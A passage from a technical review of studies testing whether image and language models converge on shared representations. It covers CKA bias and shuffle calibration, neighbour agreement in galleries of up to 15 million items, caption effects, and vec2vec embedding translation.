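The inflation also affects networks that have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove, for normally distributed data, that if the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA between two networks approaches 1 as their width increases, even when their true CKA is well below 1. The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) doesn't depend on width. RSA is also largely unaffected.

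### Why deep networks look alike

Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score among all pairs of layers. A 12-layer image model and a 32-layer language model give 384 scores to choose from. Two ten-layer networks give 100, and two hundred-layer networks give 10,000. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would lie on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9.

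In practice the increase is smaller, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and their scores are not independent. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. However, deep networks are usually wide as well, so the maximum is the highest of many scores that width has already inflated. In a test with random data, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers in each network increased from 2 to 128.

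### Calibration by shuffling

The correction compares the actual score with the scores that the same two models get when their inputs no longer match. For pictures and captions it works as follows:

1. Score every pair of layers with the correct pairing and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that picture 12 might now go with caption 803. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model, score every pair of layers again, and keep the highest score.
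3. Repeat the second step, for example 500 times. The 500 highest scores form the null distribution, which describes how similar these two models look when the pairing means nothing.
4. Add s to the 500 shuffled scores, sort all 501, and take the 476th as the threshold, t. If the pairing meant nothing, s would exceed t at most 5 per cent of the time.
5. Rescale the score:

calibrated score = max[(s − t) / (1 − t), 0]

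A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling changes nothing inside either model, so the null distribution reflects their actual widths and spread of variance. The same procedure works for any bounded measure, without a new formula for each.

The shuffled data need to go through the same layer selection as the real data. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then picked the highest result, the score still rose with depth.

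Suppose that two networks in the idealised data above have a true CKA of 0.25, and that the threshold is the average shuffled score. At a width of 768, the raw score is about 0.571 and the threshold is 0.429. At a width of 8,192, they are 0.917 and 0.889. Rescaling brings both raw scores to 0.25, even though the wider pair's raw score was much higher.

Within two families of real image models, tested on the same 1,024 pictures, the threshold also rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88). For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched those from an existing formula that removes the bias.

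The procedure assumes that the items are interchangeable. If a gallery contained twenty photographs of one church, researchers would have to shuffle in a way that preserved such groups. A calibrated score above zero can also reflect only coarse agreement, since two models that agreed only on which pictures show animals and which show buildings would probably score higher with the correct captions than with shuffled ones.

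### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 image models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure they calculated how strongly alignment correlates with the ability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
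| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The researchers calculated it for only 48 of the pairs because it takes a lot of computation. Unbiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of each kernel, so width has little effect on it. Its trend before calibration presumably came from the choice of layers.

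All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both the global and local measures, so image and language models do share some global structure. But calibration removes most of the global measures' evidence for convergence, meaning that the models share more of this structure as the language models improve. Some evidence remains, because a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but isn't zero.

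The correction affects the original paper less than it affects studies that used CKA or similar measures as evidence of convergence. Huh and colleagues had already called the trend in CKA very weak and relied on neighbours instead. Even a slight trend can be regular enough to give a high correlation. EPFL says the findings suggest that AI systems do not converge on a single universal representation, but the EPFL paper itself reports only that there is little evidence for global convergence in this setting, and presents its conclusion as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. According to Brbić, the MIT researchers responded constructively when her team contacted them before publication.

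The results were similar for video. On 1,024 video clips and their descriptions, calibrated CKA showed no trend with model ability. Neighbour agreement rose with better language models when the video model was large, but changed little when it was small.

Gröger and colleagues then tested whether models that agree on an item's neighbours also agree on how far away those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two items is exp(−distance²/2σ²), so when σ is small, only the closest pairs contribute much to the score. With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance.

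This evidence is weaker than it looks because, at σ = 0.1, two items a distance of 1 apart have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Unless many items are much closer together than that, both kernels are nearly the table of ones and zeros described earlier, and comparing them reveals little about how similar the models' representations are. With larger values of σ, alignment was significant again, but its increase with model size flattened out after calibration.

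These results led to the Aristotelian representation hypothesis that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations in his *Categories*. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours, but models with identical neighbours could still differ in the rest of their geometry. A later objection, based on a comparison with a far larger gallery, is that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse.

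### Neighbours, links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects to comparing the neighbour score with CKA because the two measures differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend survives and the other doesn't. The researchers therefore added a global measure that ignores distances, and versions of the local and global measures that take distances into account.

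The global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length. An algorithm can build the tree by going through the pairs of items from closest to farthest and linking any two that are not yet connected, even indirectly. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the earlier example of six captioned pictures, both models produce the same tree, so they would score 1 despite placing the pictures at different distances.

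After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size. Across the pairs, the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. The researchers conclude that models converge on global as well as local structure if the comparison uses which items are related rather than how far apart they are.

But the tree is less global than this suggests. Unless there are ties, it always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so there must be at least 512 of them among the tree's 1,023 links. If the items formed two distant clusters, such as animals and vehicles, only one link would cross the gap, and a difference in that link would barely affect the score. The close match with the neighbour score therefore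 partly follows from how the tree is constructed. The paper acknowledges that individual links may join nearby items and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry.

The test of distances is more informative than the one with σ = 0.1, because it keeps the shared neighbours fixed. Each shared neighbour counts in full if both models place it at the same relative distance, and for less if they disagree:

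weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the two distances, each divided by the 90th percentile of its model's distances, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A difference of 10 per cent gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. On average, the calibrated neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its original value at τ = 1, 39 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 6 per cent at τ = 0.01. The score for tree links fell slightly further at each setting. These figures would fit distances that typically differ by roughly 10 to 20 per cent between the two models. Distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to bunch together, so a gap of that size could separate a near neighbour from an ordinary item.

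Any stricter test lowers the scores, so the trend with model size is better evidence than the scores themselves. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour agreement was 0.91 when distances didn't count, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.27 at τ = 0.01. For image models, it fell less, from 0.76 to 0.62 at τ = 0.01. These trends may still overstate the agreement on distances, because the score adds up the weights of all shared neighbours, and larger models share more of them. Dividing by the number of shared neighbours would show whether the distances themselves become more alike as models grow.

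### Shared attributes as an explanation

Neither analysis explains why models should agree on neighbours but not on distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest a reason based on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents an object by adding up vectors for its attributes. A picture of a dog on a sofa might combine the directions for "animal", "fur", "furniture" and "indoors". They write the representation of an object X as

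f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. The other terms vary between networks. M(X) contains the attributes' weights, A contains their directions, and η is noise from limited training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The inner product of two objects' vectors then comes mainly from the attributes they share. Noise and bias also affect it, and the bias arises because the directions for different attributes are not exactly perpendicular. If both are small, objects that share many attributes have a large inner product in every network, so they tend to be neighbours in all of them. The exact inner products still depend on each network's weights and directions, so the distances can differ between networks.

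How precisely this determines an object's neighbours depends on the bias and noise. Suppose every object has ten attributes of equal weight, and bias and noise can shift an inner product by at most 0.1. Two objects that share at least five attributes then have an inner product of 0.4 or more. Objects that share three or four could fall on either side of 0.4, and objects that share fewer always fall below it. The argument therefore gives stronger reason to expect agreement on broad groups than on the order of items within them.

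To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from image, text and multimodal models and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation vector with a few features out of many thousands (here 32 to 128 out of 16,384). The researchers treated these features as estimates of the attributes. For language models they used only the middle layer, which avoids having to pick the best one. In samples of 1,000 captioned pictures, models usually shared more of their ten nearest neighbours when compared by sparse features instead of the original vectors, especially across modalities. This supports the idea that the attributes carry the signal the models have in common.

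With 100 neighbours, however, the sparse features consistently reduced the overlap. The researchers attribute this to the alignment being local, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of the sample. Alternatively, most pairs of items may share few active features, which would make the choice of more distant neighbours almost arbitrary.

The evidence about noise comes from English words. Language models and text-embedding models (which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search) agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to one divided by the square root of a word's frequency. Sampling error usually follows the same pattern, halving when the number of examples quadruples. The relationship held when the researchers compared only words of the same part of speech, or only words that every model processes as a single token. This offers a simple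 explanation for convergence, because stronger models have usually learned from more or better data and should have less noise in their representations.

Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that networks converge on the table of pointwise mutual information that Huh and colleagues derived. The table would cover billions of items, while the vectors in use have at most a few thousand entries. Vectors that short could reproduce the table only if a few thousand dimensions captured nearly all of it, and the researchers know of no evidence that they do.

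All of these analyses imply that models don't share exact distances, but they disagree about what else models don't share. Gröger and colleagues argue that models share local but not global structure, and Bangachev and colleagues likewise expect that networks may differ globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that, at every scale, models share relations but not distances. Comparing how models rank items that are far apart would help to decide between these views, because it would test global structure without requiring the distances to match.

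Researchers also disagree about what width does. Bangachev and colleagues point out that trained networks are far from random, and argue that greater width makes them genuinely more alike. A wider network has more room to keep the directions of different attributes nearly perpendicular, which reduces the bias. In their sparse autoencoders, these directions became more nearly perpendicular as width increased, while the original vectors did not. They take this as evidence against the explanation that the increase in similarity is due to chance.

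But the shuffled scores of real networks also rose with width, so the chance effect exists, and both effects could operate at once. Shuffling the captions leaves each network's attribute directions intact, so a real gain from width should survive calibration. Calibrated CKA showed little sign of one, which suggests that chance is the main reason CKA rose. However, the models in that comparison also differed in training data and design. Training networks that differ only in width would be a cleaner test.

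## Image-text agreement on millions of examples

Image models and language models still agreed on which items were neighbours after the correction for model size, so much of the case for their convergence now rests on that agreement. But Huh and colleagues looked for neighbours among only 1,024 captioned pictures, and in such a small set an item's nearest neighbour may still be far from it. Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros repeated the comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* with sets of up to 15 million image-text pairs.

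### Agreement for want of alternatives

If a gallery contains a photograph of a red sports car on a mountain road and only one other car, a grey saloon in a car park, an image model and a language model will probably both pick the saloon as the sports car's nearest neighbour. Any two models that can tell cars from other objects would agree on this. In a gallery with thousands of cars, the image model might pick another red car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might pick a car of the same make. The models would then disagree, even though both had found a better match than the saloon.

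The similarities suggest that this happens. Among the 1,024 captions, a caption and its nearest neighbour had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 in the language model OpenLLaMA, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Among a million captions, the average was 0.76. For pictures in the image model DINOv2, the average rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

Koepke and colleagues took a million pairs from the same Wikipedia collection and 15 million from LAION, a collection of pictures and accompanying text from the web. Duplicates would have made agreement too easy, so they removed nearly identical pictures and repeated captions, such as "Coat of arms", which appeared with 2,716 different Wikipedia pictures. They then compared the neighbours of about a thousand items each time and increased only the size of the gallery.

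With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the gallery of 1,024 to 0.008 in the gallery of 15 million. On average, a picture and its caption shared more than one of their ten neighbours in the smaller gallery, but in the larger one they shared only about one neighbour for every twelve pairs.

The measure itself could have caused the drop, since finding the same few neighbours among millions is hard for any two models. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on pairs of models of one modality. When only the nearest neighbour counted, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 in every gallery, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. No same-modality score fell by more than half, while the score between images and text fell by a factor of 50. Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison because they share a design and training data. But the score between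 DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which have different training methods, also fell much less than the image-text scores.

Several other explanations also failed to account for the decline. It remained when the researchers chose the best pair of layers separately for each gallery, corrected the scores by shuffling, or used larger models and models from other families. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions, averaging 478 words, from Google's Gemini raised the scores but did not remove the decline.

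The amount of agreement left at 15 million is harder to judge. If the two models shared only broad categories and picked at random within them, the score would fall in inverse proportion to gallery size, to about 0.00001. The actual score is several hundred times higher. But most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues examined were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Counting the near-duplicates would show whether the models also agree on anything finer than broad categories.

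### The nearest one per cent

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the gallery, at k = n/100, which gives ten neighbours among 1,024 items and 10,000 among a million.

Any two models should show some such stability if k is a fixed share of the gallery, because a larger random gallery gives a better estimate of the same quantity, the models' agreement on the nearest 1 per cent of all items. More importantly, the original experiment also measured this quantity. One per cent of Wikipedia's pictures is roughly the size of a category such as churches or football players, so two models can agree on the nearest 1 per cent while disagreeing about which churches are most alike.

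The trend with model ability also depends on neighbourhood size. In the gallery of a million, better language models still aligned more closely with DINOv2 when k was 10,000, but no longer did when k was 10. This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the neighbourhoods behind it covered about 1 per cent of the items too. The global measure based on a tree of links is affected as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that about 88 per cent of the links that image and language models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, and agreement on nearest neighbours fell by a factor of 50.

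*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers grouped pictures and captions into clusters and found that the models aligned much more strongly in how they arranged the cluster centres than in how they arranged the items inside each cluster.

The neighbour score ignores everything beyond the k-th item, so it also treats an item ranked just past k the same as one ranked far lower. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) calls the score's dependence on sample size undesirable and prefers the information imbalance, which measures how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other model's ordering. It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for unrelated representations. Computing it on the gallery of 15 million could show how badly the two models disagree about neighbours.

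Koepke and colleagues found the same decline with other modalities. They compared the language model Gemma 2 with a video model and an audio model, each on 100,000 captioned items. The score fell for small fixed k and remained stable at k = n/100. Even among 1,000 items, better language models aligned only slightly better with the video model and no better with the audio model. The terse audio captions may be part of the reason.

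### Newer language models

If alignment rises with ability, language models released since the original experiment should align even better. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pictures with 55 language models, 19 from the earlier study and 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and an open-weight OpenAI model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line relating the older models' scores to their alignment with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' alignment.

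R² measures how good the predictions are. It is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than assigning every newer model the group's average, and negative if they are worse than that.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | R², older models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
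| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext but not on the other four benchmarks, where the alignment of newer models seems to level off. Even the partial continuation depends on how models are grouped and how alignment is measured. When the researchers separated newer models trained only to predict text from those with further training, for example to follow instructions, R² was negative on all six benchmarks in both groups. It was also negative on all six when they measured alignment by RSA or CKA and corrected for chance.

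A negative R² could mean that alignment has stopped rising, or only that it is rising more slowly than before. On GSM8K, the line fitted even the older models poorly, so its failure there is unsurprising. Its failure on ARC is more informative because it fitted the older models well on that benchmark. The plateau could also come from the image models. It appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not improve the image and language models together. The test also leaves out the strongest commercial systems because the method requires access to internal activations.

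### Several captions for one picture

The mathematical argument for convergence assumes a one-to-one match between pictures and captions, which real data rarely have. Koepke and colleagues tested how the score changes without this match, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt.

If the gallery contains twelve pictures for the prompt "a dog on a beach", each picture's nearest neighbours in the image model are likely to be the other eleven. The language model has only one prompt for all twelve, so that prompt's nearest neighbours must be other prompts, such as "a dog in a park". The two sets of neighbours therefore differ even if both models represent dogs and beaches well.

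The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the researchers added pictures for each prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions for each picture. It also fell with Wikipedia pictures that naturally have several captions, and with captions that accompany several pictures. But RSA and CKA hardly changed on the generated data. This suggests that the overall arrangement of items stayed as similar across models as before, and that the neighbour score fell because of how it treats several versions of one item. Koepke and colleagues accept this and call it a limitation of the test. The fall therefore weakens the original evidence for convergence but doesn't show divergence.

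Extra captions can even raise alignment if their vectors are averaged. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) averaged the vectors of several captions of one picture. They then tested how well a linear regression could predict the language model's vectors from the image model's, and vice versa. The predictions improved up to about ten captions. Averaging several generated pictures for one caption also helped, up to about seven. Neither helped when the researchers shuffled the pairs, so the gain didn't come from averaging alone. Each caption leaves some things out, and the average is probably a fuller account of the picture than any one of them.

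*Dynamic Reflections* (2025) reports that alignment between video and text also depends strongly on how many frames and captions the models receive during the test. For DINOv2 and one video model, a formula based on these two numbers accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in the scores. Two studies can therefore report quite different alignment for the same pair of models if one supplied more captions.

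### How close the modalities come to their ceiling

A low score between images and text may mean that the modalities disagree, or only that the measure is strict. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a same-modality ceiling, the alignment between two good models of one modality. For this analysis, they switched to ImageNet's validation photographs, whose 1,000 class labels let them separate agreement on classes from agreement on the photographs within each class. Gemini captioned every photograph at several lengths, from one sentence of fewer than 15 words to descriptions of more than 1,000 words.

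Agreement between image models and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the ceiling for image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. CKA mostly reflects coarse structure, so the two results together suggest that the modalities share a broad layout but differ in the detail.

To find which directions the agreement came from, the researchers reduced each representation to its main directions of variation, then added the others step by step. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions included. CKA barely changed, because those three directions accounted for 80 per cent of its weight. Between two image models or two language models, RSA fell by at most 0.02 from its peak.

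Two results suggest that the remaining directions contain real structure, so noise alone does not explain the lower agreement. The three main directions reproduced each model's own arrangement of the photographs only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.7, and adding more directions kept improving this. Models of the same modality also agreed on the detail. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each modality represents fine structure consistently but organises it in its own way.

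Their results within classes complicate the division into coarse and fine structure. Among photographs of a single class, such as one breed of dog, agreement between the modalities reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for all photographs together. When the researchers compared the averages of each class instead, RSA was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. So agreement within classes and agreement between class averages are about equally close to their ceilings. Agreement falls furthest below its ceiling on how individual photographs relate to those of other classes, for example whether a dog on a boat lies closer to the wolves or to the ferries. An image model and a language model could agree about dogs and about boats but weight them differently when a photograph contains both.

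He and colleagues found some evidence for finer agreement using pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, for which people had recorded their preference. The preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts in every pairing of image model and language model. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared structure includes subtle distinctions. However, they compared two whole sets of pictures, and the result could also arise if people preferred the pictures that showed what the prompt asked for. The researchers' other tests support the view that the models share broad content. Turning photographs grey had no notable effect on alignment, while removing the objects or the background lowered it considerably.

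#### Longer captions

Huh and colleagues found that longer captions raised alignment but did not establish how far the gain would continue. In the ImageNet test, it stopped at 100 to 250 words. The same happened when Gemini wrote new captions for the original Wikipedia pictures, with RSA rising from 0.48 to 0.64 as the captions grew longer. Two language models given the same captions scored 0.92 to 0.99 at every length.

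The original Wikipedia captions produced lower image-text agreement than even the shortest Gemini captions. They also lowered the agreement between two language models from different families to 0.75. Lower agreement with an image model is to be expected when even language models represent the captions differently.

The plateau at 250 words may come from the method rather than from a limit on what language can convey. Averaging the vectors of several hundred tokens may lose details that the text contains. Gemini may also have filled the longest captions with details that do little to distinguish one photograph from another. A language model trained to summarise long descriptions in a single vector might make better use of them.

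### Two Umwelten

Koepke and colleagues interpret their results using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's concept of an Umwelt, the world as it exists for an animal, given what it can sense and what matters to it. A tick and a dog in the same meadow live in different Umwelten, because the tick responds to little besides warmth, touch and the smell of skin. On this view, image models and language models also have different Umwelten, which overlap in coarse structure.

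The idea leads them to distinguish two reasons for disagreement. One is missing information, as when a caption omits a car's colour, which a better caption can correct. The other is organisation. Two systems may have the same information about the car and still differ over whether colour or make matters more for similarity. Their main evidence that organisation matters is that a gap remained after longer captions had stopped helping. They conclude that a score between modalities measures how well one can translate between two differently organised maps, not progress towards a common one.

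This answers whether differences in information between modalities limit alignment in practice, which Huh and colleagues had left open. Koepke and colleagues say they do. But if the token averages lose detail, part of what looks like a difference in organisation could still come from missing information. Koepke and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which one system describes a picture in words and another reconstructs the picture from the description alone. If no description of reasonable length allows an exact reconstruction, some of the information in pictures has no practical equivalent in text, and researchers could look for the part that does.

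The first version of the paper called the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis "fragile". The latest version is more specific and separates the limits of the original test from claims about the representations. The many-to-many result concerns the limits of the test, while the missing fine agreement is a claim about the representations.

### Cleaner captions

In a November reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the trend had weakened for newer language models because of the captions. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 on several sets of 1,024 captioned pictures, using ten neighbours. Wikipedia's captions are short and noisy, whereas DOCCI, another of the datasets, has long, careful descriptions written by people.

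Across the 21 models, the correlation between MMLU results and alignment was 0.46 on Wikipedia and 0.26 on CC3M, a set with short machine-written captions. On DOCCI it was 0.66, both before and after correction for chance. ARC results had a correlation of 0.73 with alignment on DOCCI. GSM8K results did not correlate significantly with alignment. The researchers' explanation is that school mathematics has less to do with the visible world than the general knowledge in the other two tests.

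They also checked whether length alone explained the difference by having a language model shorten the DOCCI descriptions to as little as a tenth of their length. The shortened description of a toy bear, for example, kept its hat and bow but omitted its tan paws and the colour of its nose. Shortening lowered the scores, but the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. The researchers conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

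The comparison between datasets is less certain than the trend on DOCCI. With only 21 models, correlations of 0.46 and 0.66 are hard to tell apart. The datasets also contain different pictures, so the captions may not be the only cause of the difference. Shortening the DOCCI captions keeps the pictures the same but does not make the captions noisy. Adding errors and irrelevant text to them would test the effect of noise more directly.

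Herbst and colleagues also give scores for comparison. On DOCCI and on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with short captions by people, the best pairs of separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3, and pairs of models of the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together to match images with text, scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI. The similar model SigLIP 2 scored lower on both. Two models trained without each other's modality could therefore agree on neighbours better than two encoders trained together.

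This is partly because CLIP is trained to place a picture close to its own caption, which doesn't require the captions to be arranged among themselves exactly as the pictures are. CLIP was also at a disadvantage on DOCCI because most descriptions were too long for it, so the researchers had to split them and average the pieces. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model trained on both modalities, reached 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI, close to the level of same-modality pairs. This suggests that training can reduce the difference in organisation between pictures and text, at least at the level of detail that 1,024 items can reveal.

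Herbst and colleagues also reduced the language models' vectors from several thousand dimensions to about 100, and agreement on neighbours changed little. It collapsed when they compressed the vectors much further. This qualifies the finding that agreement is greatest with only three directions. Three may be enough for the broad layout that RSA and CKA measure, but the neighbours that the models share depend on many more.

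### Pictures that models agree about

All of these scores are averages over many items, which hide large differences between individual pictures. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures separately. They rotated the representations of four large image models to match one another as closely as possible, then averaged them to get a consensus. For each picture, they measured how far each model's representation was from the consensus, and called the overall spread the picture's dispersion.

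Pictures with low dispersion, meaning those the image models agreed on, also aligned best with language models. In some pairings, including those with DINOv2, their alignment was up to twice that of the other pictures. The researchers then removed a quarter of the pictures and measured alignment on the remaining 768. Removing the quarter with the highest dispersion raised alignment in every pairing of the four image models with 12 language models, and removing the quarter with the lowest reduced it. Both remaining sets were the same size, so gallery size can't explain the difference.

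Dispersion could reflect peculiarities of the four models. To check this, Hosseini and colleagues calculated it from three of them and tested whether it predicted how far the fourth would deviate from their consensus. It did, but the correlations were modest (0.21 to 0.43), and the highest was for CLIP, when another version of CLIP was among the other three models. Both versions learned from captions, which may have drawn the consensus towards pictures that are easy to describe. Repeating the analysis with image models trained without text would remove this doubt.

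Researchers don't yet know what the low-dispersion pictures have in common. They may each have one obvious subject, which leaves less room for different interpretations than a crowded street does. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) introduces a similar score for individual items and applies the approach to both language and image models, so researchers could also look for sentences that models represent differently. The choice of pictures can apparently change the alignment score about as much as the choice of model does.

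### What remains in dispute

Quanta Magazine reports that one of the main disputes about the Platonic hypothesis is over which inputs are representative, and much of the disagreement between Koepke and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues is about this. Herbst and colleagues can argue that poor captions hide structure that the models share. Their critics can reply that most text isn't a careful description of a picture, and that a hypothesis about all modalities shouldn't depend on using such descriptions.

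They also test the trend differently. Koepke and colleagues test whether a line fitted to older models predicts the alignment of newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues test whether ability and alignment are correlated across older and newer models together. Both results can be correct, because alignment could rise steeply among the older models and level off among the newest while still correlating positively with ability across the whole group. Calculating the correlation on DOCCI for the newest models alone would make the two studies easier to compare.

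Neither group disputes that image models and language models agree less with each other than models of one modality do. It is still unclear whether the gap in fine structure shrinks as models improve. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, and when they varied the gallery size while keeping the proportion of neighbours fixed, they tested only smaller galleries. Their results therefore concern the nearest 1 per cent, where Koepke and colleagues also find a trend. Agreement declined in the gallery of a million even with detailed captions, but a low score can still rise with model ability. Comparing many language models on a million carefully described pictures, with k fixed at 10, would test this directly.

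Even if the score rose, the cause would be uncertain. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) reports that a text model's alignment with image models does not correlate with its size or the size of its training corpus, and that the training objective matters more. Models trained to give altered versions of the same text similar vectors aligned better with image models than other text models did, even when they were much smaller and trained on less text. Their advantage remained on larger test sets. DINOv2 is trained in a related way, to match altered versions of the same picture. Some of the agreement between modalities may therefore come from similar training methods, in which case making language models larger would not be enough to increase it.

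## Language models trained on different data

Disagreement between image models and language models is hard to interpret because a caption never contains quite the same information as its picture. Two language models can process exactly the same sentence, so if networks converge, agreement should be easiest to find between language models. That agreement is also easier to attribute to shared training data, because developers train their language models on much of the same text.

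### Translation without paired examples

Researchers can fit a map between the vector spaces of two text-embedding models if they have enough passages that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns such a map without any shared passages. They gave it one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. The method can succeed only if the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly.

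An adapter network, A₁, takes a vector u from the first model into a shared space. A second network, T, processes it there, and another adapter, B₂, takes it into the second model's space:

translation of u = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

Two more adapters handle the opposite direction. Training combines four requirements:

- Translated vectors should look like real ones. Discriminators, networks that learn to tell the two apart, supply this adversarial loss. Others do the same in the shared space, where it should be impossible to tell which model a vector came from.
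- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model's space should come back unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged, which is called cycle consistency.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

The adversarial loss would not be enough by itself, because a translator could map passages about football to the region for medicine, and vice versa, and still produce a realistic cloud. Cycle consistency wouldn't catch this error if translating back reversed the swap. Preserving similarities rules it out, unless football and medicine relate to every other subject in the same way. For one pair of models, removing any one of cycle consistency, the preservation of similarities or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

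To measure accuracy, the researchers translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages and checked whether the nearest real vector belonged to the same passage. They used five embedding models built on three older language models, BERT, T5 and RoBERTa. In the 14 combinations where the underlying language models differed, accuracy was 82 to 100 per cent, compared with about 0.01 per cent for guessing. The other six combinations provide little evidence about the method, because they all paired models built on BERT. Their vectors matched in 99 to 100 per cent of cases without translation, presumably because the models had started from the same pretrained network.

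Training was unstable. For an unrelated pair of models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several runs, but someone with only unpaired vectors would need a way to recognise a good run without knowing the right answers.

#### Tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues trained the translators on search questions and Wikipedia passages, then tested them on other kinds of text. For models with different underlying networks, accuracy was 53 to 100 per cent on 800 tweets, but only 1 to 60 per cent on 8,192 medical records. The translations of medical records still contained useful information, since the correct record's average rank was between 18 and 1,414, compared with about 4,096 for guessing.

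The poor result on medical records doesn't establish that the models represent medicine differently. E5 and GTE, two of the models built on BERT, matched 98 per cent of the records without translation but only 54 to 60 per cent with it. For that pair, at least, the translator caused the poor result, because the map it had learned fitted Wikipedia better than hospital notes.

Even imperfect translation can expose private information. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors for a sample of 50 corporate emails into a known model's space, then used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails, as judged by a language model.

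#### A linear map

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a few standard geometric steps:

1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters. Match the clusters across models by their similarities to one another, and repeat this 30 times, because a single attempt is unreliable.
2. Describe each passage by its similarity to the cluster centres. Pair it with the average of the 50 passages from the other model whose descriptions are most alike.
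3. Find the rotation that best fits these rough pairs.
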